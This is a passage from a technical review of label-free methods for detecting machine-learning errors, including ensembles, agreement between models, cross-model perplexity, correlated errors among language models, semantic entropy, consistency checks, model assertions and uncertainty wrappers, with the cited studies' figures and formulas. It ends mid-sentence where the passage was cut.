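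The medical comparison deserves the most weight because it covers six collections and controls for regularisation. Ensembles seem to add between zero and a few hundredths of AUROC, and they require several times the computation. One specially trained network can do almost as well. On CIFAR-10, *Courtroom Analogy* (2026) reports an area under the precision-recall curve for error detection of 99.32 with five networks and 99.18 with its single network.

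Ensembles look stronger in driving, though they were compared with different methods there. In *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024), they were the best failure predictors tested, ahead of Monte Carlo dropout and two earlier monitors. Their F3 scores were 90–94%. F3 is similar to F1 but gives much more weight to catching failures than to avoiding false alarms.

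Most of the benefit of an ensemble seems to come from averaging across its members. *Failure Detection for Motion Prediction of Autonomous Driving* (2023) found that entropy from an ensemble detected errors in predicted driving manoeuvres better than entropy from one member, but that the spread between members performed poorly alone. *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) tested the detection of unfamiliar inputs, using networks trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection. Averaging the members' entropies consistently helped, but measures of their diversity did not reliably add anything.

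### Estimating average accuracy from agreement

Agreement between models can also help estimate how accurate they are on a whole data set. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) estimated classifiers' accuracy to within a few percent without any labels. The method assumes that classifiers are more likely to be right when they agree. It also uses logical constraints. If the predictions put one item in two mutually exclusive categories, at least one prediction must be wrong.

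*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) estimates accuracy after a distribution shift. Across many neural networks, accuracy on the shifted data often follows a straight line when plotted against accuracy on the original data. When it does, the rate at which pairs of networks agree tends to follow the same line, and measuring agreement needs no labels. An engineer can fit the line to the agreement rates and apply it to a network's known accuracy on the original data. If the line were "shifted = 1.2 × original − 0.30", a network with 90% accuracy on the original data would have an estimated accuracy of 78% on the shifted data.

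The method depends on an empirical pattern that sometimes fails. The two lines don't match for some other kinds of model, such as linear classifiers. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024), which applies the method to large pretrained models, lists data sets where accuracy doesn't follow a line at all, including tumour images from different hospitals. *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions* (2023) proves that even in a simple mathematical model the lines can have the same slope but different intercepts, which would bias every estimate.

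Even a perfect estimate of average accuracy is a weaker achievement than catching individual errors, because missed errors and false alarms can cancel out. *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* (2021) has an example with four items and two possible answers:

| Right answer | First model | Second model | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| − | − | − | Agreement, both right |
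| − | + | + | Agreement, both wrong |
| + | − | + | Disagreement, first model wrong |
| + | + | − | Disagreement, first model right |

The agreement rate between two models can equal the first model's accuracy even when disagreement misses many of its errors. In a four-item example, the models agree on two items and the first model is right on two, but disagreement catches only one of its two errors and raises one false alarm. With two possible answers, the agreement rate equals the first model's accuracy whenever the first model shares exactly half of the second model's errors. In the earlier example with 100 items, that would mean five shared errors, and disagreement would miss half of the first model's errors.

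### One language model reads another's answer

Comparing two language models' answers word by word is unreliable because the same answer can have many wordings. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, instead have a second model, the verifier, read the first model's answer without writing one of its own. The procedure has four steps:

1. The first model writes an answer y of T tokens to a prompt x, choosing the most likely token each time.
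2. The verifier processes the prompt and answer together in one pass, which gives its probabilities for the next token at every position in the answer. This is much cheaper than writing a long answer token by token.
3. Cross-model perplexity (CMP) applies the usual perplexity formula to the verifier's probabilities, p_v, for the tokens the first model chose:

   CMP = exp(−(1/T) × (ln p_v(y_1 | x) + … + ln p_v(y_T | x, y_1, …, y_(T−1))))

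4. Cross-model entropy (CME) averages the entropy of the verifier's probabilities at the same positions, where H_t is the entropy over its whole vocabulary at position t:

   CME = (1/T) × (H_1 + … + H_T)

In one of their examples, the first model answers "1942" when asked what year the United States entered the Second World War. Suppose that the year is a single token and the verifier assigns a probability of 0.98 to "1941" and 0.02 to "1942". CMP is then 1/0.02 = 50, a strong sign of disagreement. CME is only about 0.10, because the verifier puts nearly all the probability on one token. For a one-token answer, CME measures only the verifier's uncertainty about the question, so it doesn't depend on what the first model wrote.

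Gorbett and Jana tested pairs drawn from seven models on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects), TriviaQA (trivia questions, with or without a passage to consult) and GSM8K. The table gives the mean AUROC over 14 or 15 pairs.

| Test | First model's entropy | First model's perplexity | CMP | CME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.595 | 0.607 | 0.727 | 0.625 |
| TriviaQA with passage | 0.732 | 0.658 | 0.656 | 0.743 |
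| TriviaQA without passage | 0.779 | 0.687 | 0.750 | 0.738 |
| GSM8K | 0.584 | 0.533 | 0.623 | 0.621 |

The clear improvement is on MMLU, where CMP beat the first model's entropy by 0.13 on average. On TriviaQA the second model often added nothing. Of the four scores, the first model's own perplexity had the highest AUROC in four of the 29 comparisons, and its entropy did in eight more. When Qwen-7B processed Llama-3-8B's answers with the passage, for example, Llama's own perplexity had an AUROC of 0.885, against 0.875 for CME and 0.772 for CMP. The first model's perplexity also had the highest AUROC when OLMo-7B processed those answers, and when Qwen-7B processed Llama-1B's answers, with and without the passage.

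The verifier was also at least as accurate as the first model in every pair, so some of the benefit may come from having a better model check the answer. Gorbett and Jana argue that on MMLU a difference in training matters more than superior ability, because CMP's AUROC there was unrelated to the gap in accuracy. Some pairs support this, such as Mistral-7B checked by Llama-3-8B, where CMP scored 0.753 although Llama was only six points more accurate. But in all five comparisons where the two accuracies were within five points, CMP did worse than the first model's entropy. The most extreme case was Qwen-7B checking Mistral-7B on TriviaQA with the passage, where CMP scored 0.421, below chance, and Mistral's entropy scored 0.847.

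If the operator can let the verifier write its own answer, checking whether the two models' answers match can work much better than CMP. On GSM8K, this gave a mean AUROC of 0.898, against 0.623 for CMP. The strongest verifier solved 90% of those problems, so comparing answers with it was almost the same as checking them against the correct answers. CMP may do badly here because the verifier reads the first model's working before the final number, and a wrong number can follow naturally from wrong working.

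All seven models had between 270 million and 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models of late 2026. The results may not carry over to those larger models, because CMP also depends on the verifier not sharing the error. With Qwen-7B as the verifier for Llama-3-8B's TriviaQA answers, mean CMP was about 46,000 where only Llama was wrong and 97 where both models were right. Errors that both models made did not have similarly high CMP.

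### How often language models make the same mistake

Two models share an error when they give the same wrong answer. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) divides the number of shared errors by the number of cases where at least one model is wrong. In the example with 100 items, six shared errors give 6/14, or 43%, and one gives 1/19, or 5%. Many studies report only how often the answers match when both models are wrong, which doesn't show how many errors disagreement would catch.

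When language models get the same question wrong, they choose the same wrong answer much more often than chance would predict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second. Random choices would have matched 33% and 13% of the time. Models from the same company or with the same base architecture matched more often, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), failing models picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4%.

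Models can also be confident in the errors they share. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, compared OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with three of Anthropic's Claude models on 46 graduate-level science questions. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 50–71% of the time, while each model's overall pattern of wrong choices would predict 27–38%. Both models also tended to repeat these answers when asked again. However, each Claude model shared only 12 to 15 wrongly answered questions with GPT-4.1, and the excess agreement was not statistically significant for the largest Claude model.

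Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer models as judges of which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91–93% of the pairs, but their errors had a mean correlation of 0.56. They made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. If two models have the same error rate e and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that both are wrong is:

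P(both wrong) = e² + ρ × e × (1 − e)

With e = 0.1 and ρ = 0.56, this is 0.06, or six shared errors in 100 items. So the worked example in which disagreement catches only 4 of 10 errors is about what these judges would produce. Adding more judges of the same kind helps less than their number suggests. Hossain and colleagues calculate how many independent judges would give the same amount of statistical evidence as n correlated ones:

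n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

For the three judges this gives 3/2.12, or about 1.4.

A detector needs a second model that is accurate as well as different from the first. A very different model shares fewer of the first model's errors, but if it is less accurate, it also disagrees with more correct verdicts. The errors of leading judges and small open-weight judges had a correlation of only 0.07, but the small judges were right on just 66% of the pairs. Applying the formula to the study's averages gives an estimate that a small judge would disagree with about 57% of a leading judge's errors and 33% of its correct verdicts. A second leading judge would disagree with about 50% of the errors and only 6% of the correct verdicts.

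Different models' errors are also correlated outside multiple-choice tests. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models made rough estimates of quantities, and the errors of different models had a correlation of 0.591. By the same formula, 30 estimates from 30 such models are equivalent to about 1.65 independent ones. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. These correlations probably overstate how similar the models are, because an event that nobody could foresee pushes every forecaster's error in the same direction.

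Some pairs of models may make errors that are closer to independent. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), the errors of Claude and Gemini had a correlation of only 0.12 over 62 tasks, while the correlation for the other leading models averaged 0.90. But adding models can't reveal an error that all of them make. In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026), four models answered 3,000 yes-or-no questions about writing systems, and all four gave the same wrong answer to 172 of them.

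### Whether shared training data is the cause

Language-model companies train on much of the same public internet text, so a false claim that is common online could mislead all their models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* proposes this as one explanation for shared errors, alongside similar fine-tuning and architectures. The overlap in training text would explain why using models from different companies helps so little. Hossain and colleagues found a mean error correlation of 0.42 between leading judges from different companies and 0.40 between those from the same company.

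The test questions may explain part of the overlap. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found a question on which all 37 models chose the same "wrong" answer because the question was flawed. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found that the largest shared pattern among 24 models, beyond overall skill, was a preference for particular answer letters, and that this pattern depended on one small model. But in the study of rough estimates, an audit flagged 5.5% of the answers as possibly wrong, and removing those questions changed the models' shared error by only about 5%.

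Another possibility is that better models stop making easy mistakes, so their remaining errors are concentrated on the same difficult questions. Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, as measured by the small judges' errors, and the correlation between leading judges barely changed, from 0.465 to 0.467. But different questions may be difficult for small and large models. None of these studies trained comparable models on separate bodies of text, which would be the most direct test of the training-data explanation.

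Operators can't assume that leading models make independent errors. Disagreement can still catch the errors that two models don't share, but agreement is much weaker evidence that an answer is right than it would be if their errors were independent. Detecting disagreement doesn't require labels, but estimating what share of errors it will catch does, because someone has to identify both models' errors and count how many they share.

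## Whether an answer stays the same, and whether it breaks known constraints

An operator with only one model can still look for disagreement among its outputs. Researchers use "consistency" for several such comparisons, which catch different errors. Perturbation stability measures whether an output stays the same after a small change to the input, such as a slight rotation of a photograph. Resampling involves asking a language model the same question several times and measuring how often the answers agree. Constraint checking tests for outputs that can't all be right, such as when a car vanishes for a single video frame or a model affirms both a statement and its negation.

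### How large a change it takes to flip a label

In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh prove a limit on when changing an image can change a classifier's answer. Suppose a classifier gives a photograph logits of 4 for "cat", 1 for "dog" and 0 for "fox", so the logit margin is 3. Slightly altering the photograph then moves all three logits. The label flips to "dog" only if the gap of 3 closes, because the "cat" logit falls, the "dog" logit rises, or both.

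The size of the logit change, d, is the length of the list of changes treated as a vector:

d = √(d_1² + … + d_K²)

If "cat" falls by a and "dog" rises by b, the gap shrinks by a + b. For a given d, this sum is largest when a and b are equal and no other logit moves. Each is then d/√2, and the gap shrinks by √2 × d. Any other class starts at least as far behind as the runner-up, so it needs at least as large a change. A flip therefore requires:

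margin ≤ √2 × d

With a margin of 3 and a change of size 1, the most damaging change lowers the "cat" logit by 0.71 and raises the "dog" logit by 0.71. The label is still "cat", by a gap of about 1.59. Flipping the label would require a change of at least 3/√2, or about 2.12. Even a change that large may not flip it, for example if it raises all the logits equally.

### Why stability mostly repeats confidence

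Whether a label flips depends on the original margin and on how the logits change. The margin is already known from the original output, so stability can add information only if the logits change differently for wrong predictions than for right predictions with the same original output. Kalita and Singh tested this by sorting images into ten groups by margin and checking whether the size of the logit change separated errors from correct predictions within each group. The average AUROC was 0.515, barely above chance. The images whose labels flipped were mostly those with small margins, which a confidence threshold would have flagged anyway.

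The main comparison consisted of 201 evaluations on photographs and retinal scans, using convolutional networks, vision transformers and small ensembles. The experimenters ran the network on each original image and on six altered copies, each with one change: a rotation of 2 degrees, slightly more brightness, slightly more contrast, faint noise, slight blur or JPEG compression. The stability score combined the share of copies that got the same predicted label as the original with the average change in the top probability.

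The stability score performed worse than maximum softmax probability, most clearly in frozen convolutional networks, where only a new final layer learns from the target images. Its mean AUROC there was 0.819, against 0.876 for maximum softmax probability, a difference of 0.057 (95% interval 0.043 to 0.073), and it took 8 to 15 times as much computing time. The difference was smaller for transformers (0.855 against 0.891) and for networks trained from start to finish on the target images (0.904 against 0.920), but maximum softmax probability had the higher average in every family. Among predictions with a top probability of at least 0.9, the share of copies that kept the label had an AUROC of 0.508, so it was nearly useless for detecting confident errors.

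As with deep ensembles, the extra computation works better when the operator averages the outputs. On the networks trained from start to finish, averaging the probabilities over flipped and shifted copies of each image gave an AUROC of 0.939, compared with 0.920 for the original probabilities alone.

A network can also give stable but wrong answers because of gaps in its training data. Kalita and Singh removed 98% of the bird and cat images from a training set with ten classes. The resulting classifier recognised only 9% of the birds and cats in the test set, yet its labels for them stayed the same under 82% of the small alterations.

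Stability did add information where confidence was misleading. On photographs with added noise, the networks' average confidence exceeded their accuracy by 38 percentage points, and the stability score beat the logit margin by 0.05 to 0.11 AUROC. Blurring removes some of the noise, so a label that changes after blurring probably depended on the noise. Confidence is also misleading when an attacker has altered an image to fool the network, because such attacks raise the probability of the wrong class. At the mildest attack strength, softmax confidence separated altered images from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.37, worse than chance, while stability reached 0.83.

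Both exceptions are narrow. Adding stability to confidence raised the AUROC on noisy images by 0.13 when the experimenters fitted the combination on labelled images with the same noise, but by only 0.002 when they fitted it on images with other kinds of corruption. An attacker who knows about the stability check can evade it, but in the tests, evading it made most of the attacks fail to change the label.

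An operator can also use the flip inequality to certify answers as stable without labels. They measure the largest logit change for each image in an unlabelled sample, multiply it by √2, and find the value that 95% of the results fall below. A new image is certified if its margin is above that value. If the new images resemble the sample, at most about 5% of them will be certified and still flip. In 84 runs, 23% of images were certified, and the classifier was right on 98.9% of those, compared with 82.6% of the others. However, the guarantee covers flips rather than errors, and the rule is just a threshold on the margin that can be set without labels.

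### Stability of bounding boxes

*Cumulative Consensus Score* (Manoharan, Yin and colleagues, 2025) applies the stability idea to object detectors, which draw a box around each object they find. Changing the lighting or weather in an image doesn't move the objects, so a good detector should draw its boxes in the same places. The score measures how much the boxes overlap across altered versions of an image. It is meant to show which of two detectors does better on that image, so it can't flag an individual box as wrong.

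In tests on street scenes, choosing between two detectors by stability score gave the same result as choosing by F1, which requires labels, on 94.7% of images. That figure excludes images where the detectors had nearly the same F1 or similar stability scores. It covers 36% of the images that had a clear difference in F1. A looser cutoff kept 67% of them, but agreement fell to 75.1%.

The paper's theoretical argument also shows what the method assumes. Suppose a detector is right on each altered version with probability p, independently of the others. Two versions then have the same outcome, both right or both wrong, with probability:

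p² + (1 − p)²

Stability is 0.82 for a detector with p = 0.9 and 0.52 for one with p = 0.6, so the better detector is more stable. But stability is also 0.82 when p = 0.1. Higher stability indicates a better detector only if both detectors are right more than half the time, which an operator without labels has to assume.

### Asking the same question again

A language model normally picks each token at random according to its softmax probabilities, so asking the same question twice can give two different answers. Suppose the answer is a single token and the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.8. If the operator samples N answers using the model's unmodified probabilities, the expected share of "Canberra" is 0.8, with a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / N). For ten samples that is about 0.13, so a share anywhere from 0.6 to 1 would be unsurprising. The softmax gives the exact probability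 in one pass, so for one-token answers, resampling uses more compute to get a noisy estimate of the model's confidence.

Resampling is more useful when answers are longer. A model can reach the same answer through many wordings and lines of reasoning, and the share of samples that reach it estimates their combined probability. Resampling also works with commercial services that hide token probabilities. A related technique, self-consistency, samples several chains of reasoning and returns the most common final answer. It was designed to improve accuracy, but engineers now also use the share of samples that agree as a confidence score. For an agent, resampling means repeating the whole task, which takes far more compute than repeating a question.

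For short factual answers, sampling several times may be no better than a single pass. In *The First Token Knows*, Gabriel and Wang (2026) gave 2,000 trivia questions to each of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They measured how concentrated the model's probability was at the first content-bearing token of the answer, and compared this with agreement in meaning among ten sampled answers. The single token had a mean AUROC of 0.820, against 0.793 for the ten samples. The difference was statistically significant in only three of six comparisons, so the two signals appear about equally good. Combining them raised the AUROC by just 0.021, which suggests that most of the information in the ten samples was already present in the first token. The experiment doesn't cover long answers, whose first token may have little to do with the facts that follow.

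### Semantic entropy

Counting agreement among longer answers requires some way to recognise that "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" are the same answer. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, solve this by grouping answers by meaning before measuring their spread:

1. The model answers the same question several times, typically ten.
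2. A second language model, or a smaller model trained for the purpose, checks pairs of answers for entailment. Two answers go into the same group if each implies the other. "Canberra" and "an Australian city" would go into different groups, because only the first implies the second.
3. The semantic entropy is the usual entropy, with each group's share of the answers in place of a class probability.

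The table works this out for three imaginary sets of ten answers about the capital of Australia.

| Sampled answers | Entropy by wording | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 4 "Canberra", 3 "It's Canberra", 2 "Sydney", 1 "Melbourne" | 1.28 | 0.80 |
| 5 "Canberra", 5 "It's Canberra" | 0.69 | 0 |
| 10 "Sydney" | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, entropy by wording would make a correct answer look doubtful, and grouping answers by meaning prevents this. In the third row, the semantic entropy is zero even though the model is wrong every time.

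Farquhar and colleagues designed the method for confabulations, their term for wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. When they asked one model for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, for example, it sometimes gave the right protein variant and sometimes a different one. They state that the method does not help when a model is systematically wrong. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) instead uses "confabulation" for an error that recurs however the question is worded.

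Across 30 combinations of tasks and models, semantic entropy had a mean AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy without grouping answers by meaning, 0.698 for P(True), and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's activations. Grouping can also introduce errors. When a model gave the launch date of a television service as "1998" in some samples and "1 October 1998" in others, the method put the answers into separate groups and flagged a correct answer.

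Long texts need an extra step, because two biographies of the same person can differ by covering different facts. Farquhar and colleagues split each biography into individual claims, had a language model write questions that each claim would answer, and computed the semantic entropy of new answers to those questions. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) skips the questions and draws 25 new responses to the original prompt, sorts them by whether they support, contradict or don't address the claim, and measures the entropy of those three groups. A claim that all 25 responses contradict therefore scores zero, the same as a claim they all support.

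### How semantic entropy performs on newer models

The 2024 results came mostly from models that are now several generations old. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) tested semantic entropy on seven data sets with four models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4. For GPT-5.4, the AUROC was between 0.48 and 0.51 on four data sets, including finance questions and reading comprehension, and about 0.62 on the other three. Across the models, the sampled answers often all fell into one group even when the answer was a hallucination. This happened for 39% to 99% of the questions answered with a hallucination, depending on the data set.

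Some of this failure comes from how the study grouped answers. Pawar and colleagues converted each answer to a vector and grouped answers with similar enough vectors, instead of checking whether the answers entailed each other. Two cheque amounts that differ by one digit can have very similar vectors, although neither amount implies the other. A variant that keeps the exact similarities instead of forming groups raised GPT-5.4's AUROC from 0.500 to 0.774 on cheques and from 0.492 to 0.750 on synthetic financial summaries. The sampled answers must therefore have differed in informative ways that the grouping discarded. But the same variant reached only 0.538 on the finance questions and 0.549 on reading comprehension, so grouping doesn't explain all of the failure.

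Token probabilities helped somewhat. A score based on how much the model's average token probability varied between samples had an AUROC of 0.721 on the finance questions and 0.745 on reading comprehension. Across all four models, classifiers trained on both kinds of signal most often gave the best results, but they need labelled examples from the target domain. Each data set had at most 200 questions, so many of the differences between methods are uncertain. Semantic entropy still detects answers that vary in meaning, but an operator can't assume that the AUROC of 0.790 reported in 2024 applies to a current model.

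### Consistent wrong answers

The main reason for the decline may be that newer models repeat a larger share of their errors. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call an error self-consistent if the model's most likely answer is wrong and 15 sampled answers all have the same meaning as it. They tested nine models from two families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on trivia and science questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. Resampling can catch only inconsistent errors, so it catches a smaller share of all errors as models improve.

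Semantic entropy had AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent errors and 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. The low scores on self-consistent errors follow almost directly from the definition, because an error counts as self-consistent only if its samples don't vary, and hardly any correct answer can vary less. The results for P(True) are more informative because it asks the model a different question instead of repeating the original. P(True) also did worse on self-consistent errors than on inconsistent ones, but its AUROCs on the self-consistent errors were still 0.53 to 0.75.

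Ding found that a model can answer difficult questions consistently and still often be wrong. In a set of 265,000 sampled answers, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 77% of the graduate-level science questions, and 48% of those highly consistent answers were wrong. Its error rate over all the questions was 52%, so selecting for high agreement lowered the error rate by only four percentage points. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini was slightly more accurate but less consistent, and 36% of its highly consistent answers were wrong.

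The pattern also appears in more recent models and on professional exam questions. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on financial questions, mostly from analyst exams. They altered each question in up to ten ways, such as paraphrasing it, reordering the options, translating it or adding irrelevant details, and also repeated it with different reasoning prompts. Each kind of alteration had three variants. An answer counted as highly consistent if agreement across the original and its variants scored at least 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1.

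| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Highly consistent | 19,579 | 1,213 |
| Less consistent | 1,577 | 801 |

Of the 2,014 wrong answers, 60% were highly consistent, and in 77.7% of those the model gave the identical wrong answer to every variant. Flagging answers with low consistency would therefore catch 40% of the wrong answers, while also flagging 7.5% of the correct ones. Consistency is still informative, since less consistent answers were wrong 34% of the time and highly consistent ones 6%. But an operator who releases only the highly consistent answers lets most of the errors through. A stricter threshold hardly helps, because nearly all of these errors remained even when Zhang and colleagues required perfect consistency.

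A second model may catch some of the errors that resampling can't. Tan and colleagues found that on the questions where one mid-sized model made self-consistent errors, a larger model from another company consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. The overlap may be greater among leading models. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were both consistently wrong on 159 financial items, about 3.5 times the number expected if the models' errors were independent.

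### Rules that outputs must obey

Constraint checks start from something a person knows about the task. Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020), in *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, adapted the idea from ordinary software, where programmers insert assertions that raise an alarm if a value is impossible. A model assertion is a short function that reads a model's recent inputs and outputs and returns a number showing how badly they break a rule. The paper's rules include these:

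- A car that a detector finds in one video frame and again shortly afterwards should not be missing in between.
- Three vehicles should not occupy almost the same place in an image.
- An object that a laser scanner detects should also appear in the camera's detections.
- A diagnosis from a heart trace should not switch to another rhythm and back within 30 seconds.

Each rule took at most 60 lines of code. Kang and colleagues inspected 50 random alarms from each rule and found that the model had made a real error in 88% to 100% of them. In street video, some of the errors involved boxes in the top 6% by confidence, so a confidence threshold would have missed them.

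The high precision shows that alarms on these data deserved attention, but not how many errors the assertions missed, because the experimenters checked only cases that had raised an alarm. Precision also depends on how common errors are, and they may have been unusually common here, because the television footage came from segments already known to cause problems and the street-video detector had been trained on still images. The confidence result also needs care, because a missing box has no confidence score, so for flickering cars the researchers used the average confidence of the boxes in the surrounding frames. No confidence threshold could flag a missing box, which may be a better argument for the assertion than the percentile.

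### Learning a detector's error rates from object permanence

Constraints can be used to estimate a model's error rates as well as to flag individual mistakes. *MetaCOG* (Berke, Azerbayev and colleagues, 2021) uses them to estimate, without any labelled images, how often an object detector misses each kind of object and how often it reports one that isn't there. It assumes that the objects in a room stay put while a camera moves around, and that no two objects occupy the same space. It also needs the camera's position for every frame.

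Suppose a location is in view in 20 frames and the detector reports a chair there in 15. The simplest explanation is that the chair exists and the detector missed it five times. If a second location is also in view in 20 frames but the detector reports a bowl there only once, the bowl probably doesn't exist. MetaCOG makes these inferences probabilistically for all the objects at once. Better estimates of the detector's error rates improve its guesses about which objects are present, and those guesses in turn improve the estimates.

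After 50 short videos of simulated rooms, the estimated error rates correlated with the true ones at 0.878. Berke and colleagues also ran a control version with the same assumptions about objects but fixed error rates instead of learned ones. The table gives the accuracy on new videos for three object detectors.

| Detector | Detector alone | With fixed error rates | With learned error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
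| RetinaNet | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| DETR | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.32 |

For Faster R-CNN, the constraints made the results worse until the system had learned the right error rates. For DETR, almost all of the gain came without learning, perhaps because the fixed rates were already close to the true ones. The system corrects errors as well as detecting them, and it needs no labels once the detector exists. But it works in a simulated room because it assumes that objects stay still, and that assumption would fail on a street, where people and cars move.

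### Constraints on language, and where their information comes from

For language models, the closest counterpart is the logical rule that the probabilities of a statement and its negation must add up to 1. If a model gives a probability of 0.9 to a statement and 0.6 to its negation, at least one of them is wrong. A similar rule could have helped in the financial study, where one of the ten alterations reversed the meaning of the question so that the right answer had to change. Giving the same answer to both versions guarantees at least one error, but the study scored an unchanged answer as consistent, as it did for paraphrases. Of the highly consistent wrong answers in that category, 85.7% were identical across all the variants. A check that required the answer to change would have flagged those cases, while a check for agreement counted them as reliable.

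Other rules for text could require that the rows of a financial table add up to the stated total, or that a person's death not come before their birth. Like the rules for video, each covers only a narrow set of errors, and somebody has to think of it. Some systems learn their rules from labelled data instead.

Constraints can supply information that stability and resampling lack, but this depends on the rule. If Australia moved its capital to Sydney after a model's training had ended, the model would still answer "Canberra" with the same probability, stability under rewording and semantic entropy, although the answer would now be wrong. All three scores depend only on the model and the question, so a change in the facts doesn't affect them. The negation rule would also miss the error, because the model could affirm "Canberra is the capital" and deny "Canberra is not the capital". Logical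 rules hold whatever the facts are, so a consistent set of false answers will always pass them.

A constraint based on the physical world excludes some possibilities that logic allows, and checking it usually brings in more data. The flicker assertion compares a frame with neighbouring frames that show the same car, and the sensor assertion compares the camera with a separate instrument. For text, an equivalent check would compare an answer with a document, a database or the result of running some code. The perturbation check also relies on a fact about the world, that rotating a photograph by 2 degrees doesn't turn a cat into a dog. This fact adds little because, at the same margin, correct and incorrect predictions respond to the rotation in much the same way.

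A rule catches only the errors that break it, even when it draws on information from outside the model. For example, an assertion that checks whether objects flicker in and out of a video will not flag the error if the detector misses a parked car in every frame. A laser scanner might still detect the car, unless the scanner's own model also misses it.

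## Conditions of the input and distance from the training data

A detector can also use the input alone to tell that an answer is risky. For example, a camera classifier makes more mistakes in fog, and a language model may make more mistakes about obscure people. Engineers can judge whether a model handles a given kind of input well in two ways. They can list conditions under which it tends to fail, such as rain, a dirty lens or an unfamiliar location. Or they can measure how far the model's activations on the input are from its activations on the training data, even if they don't know what makes the input unusual.

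### Uncertainty wrappers

An uncertainty wrapper is separate software that estimates, from the circumstances of the input, the chance that a model's output is wrong. It needs no access to the model's inner workings. Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022), in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*, describe how it works:

1. A quality model measures "quality factors" such as rain or dirt on the lens, using an instrument such as a rain sensor or a second network trained to recognise rain.
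2. A decision tree asks yes-or-no questions about these factors and sorts the inputs into groups with similar error rates.
3. Engineers run fresh labelled data through the tree and count the errors in each group. To allow for chance, the wrapper reports an upper limit on the error rate instead of the observed rate.
4. A scope check tests whether the input falls within the conditions the designers intended, for example whether the car's GPS position is in Germany.

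The upper limit on the error rate matters most in small groups. A group with no errors in 200 independent examples could still have a true error rate as high as 3.4%, at 99.9% confidence.

An expert can read a decision tree and check whether it makes sense, but the tree's estimates jump at the boundaries between groups. If the tree splits at 15 metres, a pedestrian at 14.9 metres can get a very different estimate from one at 15.1 metres. Gerber and colleagues tried five smoother alternatives, all of them harder to interpret. The most promising was a random forest, which averages the estimates of many trees.

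Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, tested wrappers that use the conditions of the input to estimate the chance that a classifier of German traffic signs is wrong. They took image series of a car approaching a sign and added nine kinds of simulated problem, including haze, motion blur and a steamed-up lens. They scored the wrapper with the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the estimated chance of an error and what happened (1 for an error, 0 otherwise). The wrapper scored 0.0661, only about 9% lower than the 0.0726 that always reporting the average error rate would have scored.

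Combining images brought a much larger improvement. A majority vote over the images of a sign so far lowered the classifier's error rate from 7.9% to 5.6%. For these voted labels, always reporting the average error rate would have scored 0.0526, and a wrapper that used only the conditions scored 0.0498. Adding features of the series, such as the share of images that got the same label, lowered the score to 0.0356, so most of the benefit came from consistency across images. Agreement among these images was probably more informative than agreement among altered copies of one photograph, because each image was a new and closer view of the sign.

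With these features, the wrapper could put 65.9% of cases in a group with an error rate of at most 0.72%, at 99.9% confidence. That guarantee may be too optimistic, because the calibration images were variations on only 392 filmed approaches, and a limit that treats them as independent overstates how much evidence they provide.

Wrappers also help less when the model is already accurate. *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) applied them to small networks that identify types of white blood cell. Extra quality factors gave no improvement over the raw measurements for B cells and T cells, which the networks identified very accurately, but they helped for natural killer cells, which were harder to identify. All the test data in this study and the one on traffic signs were in scope, so neither study included a scope check, and their results don't show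 how well a scope check works.

### Error-detecting rules

A simpler way to use conditions is to write them as rules. Shakarian, Simari and Bastian (2025), in *Probabilistic Foundations for Metacognition via Hybrid-AI*, give the general form:

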